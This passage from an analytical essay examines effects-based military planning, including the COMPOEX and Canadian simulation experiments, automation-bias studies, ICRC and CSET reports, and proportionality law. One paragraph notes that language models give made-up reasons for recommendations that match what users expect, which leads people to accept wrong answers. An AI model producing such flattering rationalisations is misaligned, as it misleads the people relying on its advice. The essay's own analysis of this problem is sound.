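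Critics and defenders of effects-based operations cited the same wars as evidence. Mattis wrote that precision strikes alone had proved ineffective in the Gulf War of 1991 and in Kosovo in 1999. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bastardization of Airpower* called effects-based operations "wildly successful" in both. They were partly judging different things, since a strike can fail on its own and still contribute to a successful campaign. But people can't tell from a war's outcome alone which part of the plan produced it, as the uncertainty about why Milosevic gave in shows.

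The same difficulty weakens Mattis's main example. He cited assessments that blamed Israel's poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006 partly on its effects-based doctrine. One Israeli general called the doctrine completely mistaken. But Mattis acknowledged that the failure had several causes, and nobody can rerun the war with a different doctrine. The complaint that officers couldn't understand the terminology is easier to accept, because someone could check it by asking them.

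The evidence supports much of what Mattis wrote about prediction. Uncertainty compounds along a causal chain, the Duke University model of civil war gave almost no warning of Libya or Syria, and nobody has shown that a PMESII model can reliably forecast how a society will react to an attack. *Effects-Based Approaches to Operations*, a Canadian volume edited by English and Coombs (2008), comes close to the same view, though it is more sympathetic to the effects-based approach. In it, Colonel J. F. Cottingham distinguishes a fairly mature version of the approach for fighting wars from a broader version that would use every instrument of national power. He concludes that the broader version still lacked the tools to make it practical.

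But Mattis's general statement goes too far. An uncertain forecast can still be better than a guess, as weather forecasts are. Davis's definition of effects-based operations already included probabilities, so criticizing claims of certainty doesn't refute it. A commander who drops the model is also still forecasting. An order to close the crossing "in order to turn the council against the rebels" contains the same causal claim as the influence net, without the numbers or the link through food prices.

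His exception for closed systems should also be limited, because people repair and reroute networks, as the Iraqis did in 1991. A power grid is close to a closed system for a few hours after an attack. Over the following weeks, a forecast has to account for repair crews, spare parts and how the government distributes the remaining electricity. The argument that the approach works for well-understood systems is therefore strongest for physical effects over short periods.

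The defence that tracing the effects of each action is a valuable habit of thought is harder to assess, because a failed forecast can't count against it. A successful campaign therefore can't count for it either, and the defence doesn't support the probabilities that a program computes. Someone could test the habit's value directly by comparing staffs that trace effects with staffs that plan as usual. The test needn't involve software and would be much cheaper than another large model.

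## How planners use, trust and answer for the forecasts

In an experiment, Hansberger and colleagues watched 25 people plan for Afghanistan using COMPOEX, DARPA's suite of linked PMESII models. They compared some of the results with the work of a separate planning cell that used an older method. This comes fairly close to comparing a staff that traces effects with one that plans as usual.

### Two weeks with COMPOEX

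The participants were eight senior mentors and 17 planners. Fifteen had a military background, ten came from government or civilian work, and only 13 had any experience of Afghanistan. They spent the first week learning the software and the second writing a plan, in teams for security, governance and reconstruction. A planner placed an action on a timeline, ran the models, and looked at which conditions changed and why.

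| | COMPOEX participants | Comparison cell |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-hours to build the models or network | 745 | About 8,000 |
| Actions | 592 explored in five days | A standard list of 150 |
| Effects developed | 10 in five days, with 6 more begun | 5 in more than two months |

The 745 hours include 145 for a workshop where people who knew Afghanistan proposed explanations of the conflict.

The two groups built different things, which makes the large gap between them hard to interpret. The cell's 8,000 hours went into a database of relevant people, places, things and their connections, and the researchers didn't know how much help it had from regional experts. Counting actions also measures how much a staff tried, which is weak evidence of whether its plan was good. In a 40-hour week, 592 actions is about one every four minutes, or one every 12 minutes for each of the three teams. Hardly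 anyone could trace a forecast through a suite of joined models in that time, so the participants probably accepted most results as given.

To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants to rate how closely pairs of concepts, such as the Afghan government and regional power brokers, were related. Software turned the ratings into a map that linked the most closely related concepts. The researchers did this four times in nine days and compared each map with that of one expert, a former special adviser to the US embassy in Kabul. The similarity started close to the comparison cell's and nearly doubled, but it ended no higher than 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical maps.

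The participants probably learned something about Afghanistan. But they had also read background papers and discussed the country for two weeks. No control group did the same without the models, so nobody can tell what COMPOEX contributed. Relying on a single expert was another weakness, because a participant who knew something the expert didn't would lose marks. Hansberger and colleagues called their results only suggestive.

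Participants also rated their trust in the models on a seven-point scale. The average stayed near the middle throughout, rising slightly among the senior mentors and falling among the planners. Perhaps the planners saw more of the models' faults, but the researchers didn't test that explanation. As the week went on, the three leaders spent less time with the tools and more time with their planners, so they increasingly heard about forecasts from someone else. In the Global war game of 2001, most operators never sought out the model's results.

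Participants rated the models much higher for exploring the situation than for predicting it, as the designers had hoped. The average rating for predictive value was neutral, which was still generous because nobody had tested the models against events in Afghanistan. The two uses are also hard to separate in practice, because a planner who explores twenty actions and keeps the three that did best has relied on the model's predictions for all twenty.

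On a separate questionnaire, participants gave COMPOEX its highest scores for letting them try actions singly and in combination. They scored it below neutral on whether the plan had branches to allow for competing theories and ambiguous data. The low score seems more important than the trust ratings, because the workshop was meant to develop several theories of the conflict. If the final plan depended on only one theory, the staff could still have chosen the wrong one, even after exploring 592 actions.

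Three experienced observers rated planning with COMPOEX above traditional planning on four of the questions, and did not rate traditional planning significantly higher on any. However, they scored traditional planning beforehand, from general experience, without watching a staff do it. Nobody compared the forecasts with what later happened in Afghanistan, so it is unclear whether participants were right to trust the models or to ignore them.

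### A decision tool against teams of reservists

Unlike the COMPOEX experiment, a Canadian exercise had a right answer. *Collaborative Decision Making in a Simulated Stability Operations Exercise*, by Lafond, Beattie and colleagues, describes how 32 naval reservists, in eight teams of four, tried to stabilise a failing state in a simulation. The teams divided their resources among seven kinds of action, such as humanitarian aid and training local forces. Nine conditions, including governance and the population's allegiance, influenced one another, sometimes after a delay. Each team had up to seven turns, each representing six months, to bring eight of the conditions out of the danger zone.

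Each team played three times. In the first two attempts, members saw only part of the situation and couldn't communicate. In the third, they saw everything, talked freely and shared resources. Half the teams took a three-hour course on thinking about complex systems before the third attempt.

The researchers then built a planning tool in a spreadsheet. For every pair of conditions, a user rates the effect of the first on the second from -3 (very bad) to 3 (very good), once for when the first is very low and once for when it is very high. The tool subtracts the first rating from the second. If the ratings are -2 and 1, the result is 3, so raising the first condition helps. The tool reduces the benefit as a condition nears its maximum, then totals the benefits of raising each condition. Governance scored 19 of the 107.5 points for all nine conditions, and the population's allegiance scored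 16.

An action earns a share of those points according to how much it improves each condition. Building up the government's capacity had a value of 3 for governance and 2 for allegiance, so its score was

3 × 19/107.5 + 2 × 16/107.5 = 0.83.

The seven actions together scored 3.91, so the tool recommended spending 21 percent of the resources on this one.

| Who chose the actions | Average score |
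|---|---|
| Random choices, over 300 runs | 30.2% |
| Teams, first attempt | 33.5% |
| Teams, second attempt | 41.75% |
| Teams, third attempt, with sharing | 58.88% |
| The tool | 66% |

A team that reached the goal on the last turn would have scored 72 percent, so the tool avoided disaster but didn't quite reach the goal. The teams did badly at first. A quarter of their attempts scored below the average for random choices, nearly always when the members couldn't communicate.

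The teams never used the tool, so the exercise doesn't show that it helps anyone plan. Lafond and colleagues reported that the tool had a statistically significant lead over the teams, but their average included attempts in which the teams lacked the simulation's full list of relations, which the tool had. The teams had the full list only on their third attempt, when the tool led by about 7 points. They had also practised twice by then. The researchers attributed about 8 of the 17 points the teams gained between the second and third attempts to practice, and said that eight teams were too few for reliable conclusions.

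The tool ignores delays, assumes every relation is linear and follows an action only as far as its second-order effects. These gaps matter for indirect effects, but the tool still did well. This suggests that people struggle to combine many influences even when given a correct list, and that simple arithmetic can help. In a real country nobody has the correct list, and the tool would combine false links in the same way as true ones.

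### Trusting software too much and too little

People show automation bias when they rely on software more than it deserves, and algorithm aversion when they reject its advice even though it is good. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested for both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile and then received advice. They found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

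In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft by its wings and tail. Then an AI or a human analyst offered an opinion, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

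The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. These estimates are a better guide to how often people follow a bad recommendation.

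Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of all trials, but the way the researchers counted probably inflated this figure. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers treated people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so someone who was right from the start, and stayed right when the AI agreed, may have counted as rejecting it. The paper describes a filter that kept only trials where the advice contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials is about what the experiment would produce without one. The study is fairly good evidence about over-reliance but weak evidence about aversion.

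The comparison can't show that military training caused the difference either, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets already knew more about AI.

Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing", and 4.6 percent of the time when it was described as still in testing. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was human or AI. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right in this experiment, although paying attention to testing is sensible. Officers may defer in the same way to a causal model that its owners call "validated".

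Identifying an aircraft is also much easier to check than forecasting a council's decision. The participants had a picture and a guide to the correct answer. A planner who receives a forecast of 0.51 has nothing similar to check it against, so the participants' error rates don't apply to planners.

Kahn and colleagues cite a possibly more relevant finding from other fields, that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. An effects tool will usually be right about whether a bombed bridge is impassable. After twenty correct forecasts of that kind, a staff may believe the twenty-first, about the council, without noticing that it concerns a different kind of effect.

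Rejecting software's output can be just as deadly. The American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a task closer to a planner's work. Twenty-nine German soldiers had 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions about the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using 50 news reports, many of them irrelevant or contradictory. Fourteen soldiers had AI search, automatic summaries and labels for names and places, while the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

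The AI group scored 18.2 points on average and the other group scored 11.5. Most of the advantage came from questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the area. On questions that needed an argument, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, although a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit. The AI group's probability estimates were also somewhat closer to those of seven experienced analysts. Some of the group's estimates were forecasts, such as whether Syria would admit responsibility, but the researchers scored them against the analysts' opinions instead of what happened.

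The soldiers with AI were no more confident than the others, which is mildly reassuring. But Nitzl and colleagues included two trick questions, and the AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that looked relevant. One was which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed. None did, but the software supplied an answer anyway. Newer language models may handle this better, and a staff can check its own software by asking it a few questions whose correct answer is "nothing in these reports".

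### Scope, data and the people using the software

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises commanders to look at a system's scope, its data and how people work with it (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025).

A system's scope is the job it was built and tested to do. Software can fail outside its scope, as models of shopping and traffic did when habits changed in the 2020 pandemic. Probasco and colleagues want extra scrutiny for forecasts of what people will do. Even the weather, which follows physical laws and has long been measured, can be predicted reliably only a week or so ahead. They add that few models of tactics or operations that go beyond physics have been adequately validated.

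Some uncertainty will remain whatever the staff does. Thousands of tosses can establish that a coin is fair, but they don't help anyone predict the next toss. Similarly, with better intelligence the staff might find that 0.51 was too high or too low for the council, but they probably still couldn't give a definite yes or no.

Good data is scarce because the important events are rare and the enemy hides information. There have been hundreds of uprisings at most, which gives a machine very few examples to learn from. Probasco and colleagues think traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable in such cases, because an analyst can use knowledge of the particular place. This supports using models that experts write themselves, though the experts may still be wrong. An influence net has no training data to inspect, but a reviewer can instead check whether the notes beside each causal strength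 support the number.

The made-up reasons a language model gives for a recommendation tend to match what the user expects, which makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Headquarters can also trust the software too much. If a tool appears to do the work of many people, someone will want to reassign them. Kahn and colleagues mention an American corps that used 20 people and the Maven Smart System to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in Iraq. Some of those 2,000 were presumably, in effect, checking the work.

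The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a related worry about software that combines many steps of analysis. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel that opens with the organisation's own observations, describes a chain of analysis in which people used to take part at every step. If software turns the whole chain into a single recommendation, people are left to decide only whether to trust the software, a danger the ICRC calls a "rubber stamp".

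Most of the ICRC's concerns are about machine learning, which it contrasts with older rule-based systems that always give the same output for the same input and are easier to explain. An influence net belongs with the older systems. But a commander who sees only "Closure and food aid: 0.51" on a slide can still accept the figure without scrutiny. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge an output, check it against another source, and have time to think. An influence net makes its output easier to understand and challenge, but it doesn't give users more time to think.

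### Judging the expected harm to civilians

The proportionality test in the law of armed conflict requires weighing expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct" military advantage, and the ICRC insists that a person must do this. Commanders may use a program's estimate, but they and their superiors stay responsible for the decision and can't pass that responsibility to the software or its sellers.

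The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time, so an attack isn't unlawful merely because it caused more harm than forecast. The law also requires commanders to take all feasible precautions and to consider information from every available source. The ICRC therefore thinks one system's output alone is unlikely to be enough. No rule sets a number of deaths, or a probability, at which harm becomes excessive.

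Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm a commander must count. The treaty rule, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attaches the word "direct" to the military advantage but not to the harm. The Red Cross and many scholars conclude that a commander must count any indirect harm that is reasonably foreseeable. The US Defense Department takes a narrower view. Under its Law of War Manual, a commander should count deaths in a hospital that loses power soon after an attack on a power plant, but need not count harm that is too remote, partly because it is hard to predict.

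The two sides agree about the hospital but disagree about where to stop. Counting the steps in a causal model won't settle this, because the modeler chooses how many steps to draw. A modeler can link the closed crossing directly to hunger, or put traffic, deliveries, stocks and prices in between. The added steps change hunger from a direct effect to an indirect one, even though nothing in the town has changed.

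A model's forecasts affect what a commander can foresee. If a model gives a 0.6 probability that losing a crossing will raise food prices, the commander can hardly claim that hunger was unforeseen. This creates an incentive to leave the link between the crossing and food prices out of the model. But the omission would be a poor excuse, because a reasonable commander would know that food is transported over the crossing.

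The river model can't yet support this judgement. It includes food prices because they influence the council, but expensive food is not in itself death or injury. To include such harm, the staff would have to add a statement such as "Residents become seriously ill from hunger" and ask a doctor or an aid worker about it. If the planner bombs the crossing, food aid becomes a precaution as well as a way to win over the council, because it keeps food prices down. The commander would then need a good reason not to send it. Separate rules forbid starving civilians as a method of warfare.

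Many lawyers don't accept a political gain as a military advantage, so the council's change of mind may not count in the comparison. On that view, the commander has to weigh the expected harm against only the cut in the rebels' supplies, and the forecast of the council's change of mind, which the planner cares about most, has no bearing on the legal judgement.

### Who should check what

The commander answers for the decision but is badly placed to check most of the model, so the checking has to be divided among several people, and each needs to know when to say no. The times below are rough estimates for a net of about 30 links.

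| Role | What they can know | Time they need | When they should reject the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model builder | Whether the software follows its rules, and which values are defaults or overrides | An hour or two after each change | A hand calculation gives a different answer, or the choice of plan depends on a default |
| Regional expert | Whether each link is true of this place, and who might react in a way nobody has drawn | Two hours before the operation, then half an hour after any major event | A link that matters is false, or an obvious reaction is missing |
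| Independent reviewer | Whether the sources support the numbers, and how earlier forecasts turned out | Half a day | The best plan changes within the range over which the experts disagree, or nobody can produce the source for a decisive link |
| Planner | What the units will really do and when | An hour for each set of plans | The plan in the model differs from the plan in the orders, or the forecast comes too late for the decision |
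| Commander | The purpose, the acceptable risk and what other advisers think | Twenty minutes with a one-page summary | Nobody can explain the result in plain words, or the expected harm would be excessive |

The model builder signs for the arithmetic and the regional expert for the council's politics, because neither can vouch for the other's part. Since the builder and the planner also want the forecast to be useful, the reviewer should do neither job and should report to someone other than the planner. If a small headquarters has no one to spare, another headquarters could do the review remotely, since the reviewer needs the diagram, the notes and the change log more than to be there in person.

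The planner's check is the most likely to go wrong unnoticed. Suppose the model has food convoys leaving two days before the closure, but the transport officer delays them by a week because of a truck shortage. The forecast on the slide is now for a plan that nobody intends to carry out, and the planner is probably the only person who would know.

Without understanding CAST logic, a commander can still ask what would make the plan worse than doing nothing, which number the experts were least sure of, and who disagreed and why. If nobody disagreed, the commander might reasonably wonder whether anyone checked the forecast. The commander also shouldn't treat four approvals as four independent pieces of evidence, because all four people worked from the same diagram.

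CSET recommends arrangements that would support this division. Commanders would decide in advance where and when their staff may use a system. Operators would have to qualify, and units would renew their certification regularly. A designated officer would record the system's flaws and the users' mistakes, as the services already do for accidents. For effects forecasts, that officer should also record which forecasts reviewers reject and what happens afterwards. Without those records, the staff can't learn whether reviewers are rejecting good forecasts.

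### When there is no time to check

A sceptic could say that these checks will be nominal in a real headquarters. If the commander wants an answer by noon, the reviewer might get ten minutes to check 30 links, and everyone will sign anyway. The ICRC notes that speed is one of the main reasons armed forces want these systems. They seem unlikely to spend the time they save on review. Kahn and colleagues write that, in the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

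People make mistakes without software too, as defenders of the tools usually point out. The Canadian teams barely beat random choices on their first attempt, and NATO's leaders expected Milosevic to give in within days. But nobody is proposing to plan without human judgement, so the useful comparison is whether a staff does better spending ten minutes on a model it can't properly check or spending them thinking and arguing. Neither COMPOEX nor the Canadian exercise tested that. The German experiment comes nearest. Under time pressure, its software clearly helped people find facts, but it did not clearly help with anything more complicated.

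Doing most of the checking before the crisis would answer part of the sceptic's case. The regional expert can go through the links weeks ahead, and the reviewer can then identify the ones that decide the choice of plan. If there are three of those among 30 links, a reviewer with ten minutes can spend more than three minutes on each, instead of about 20 seconds on each of the 30. This works only if the crisis resembles the one the staff prepared for, and in the 2001 war game it didn't for long.

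A headquarters can also find out whether its reviewers really check the forecasts by repeating the test with secretly reversed links during exercises, this time mixing 20 altered forecasts with 20 sound ones. If the reviewers catch only four of the altered forecasts, their approval is very weak evidence that a forecast is sound. If they catch all 20 but also reject 18 of the sound ones, they are no better at telling good forecasts from bad. The test takes almost no resources, and without it, people arguing about whether forecasts are "meaningfully" reviewed will mostly be relying on impressions.

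When there really is no time, the staff should put less weight on the numbers. It can still use a diagram from an earlier crisis as a list of side effects to think about, which takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on anyone's estimates of causal strength. It can also prefer actions it can undo. The ICRC points out that armed forces already recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. At the river, the planner could send the food convoys today, since they can turn round, and decide later about bombing the bridge, which can't be undone.
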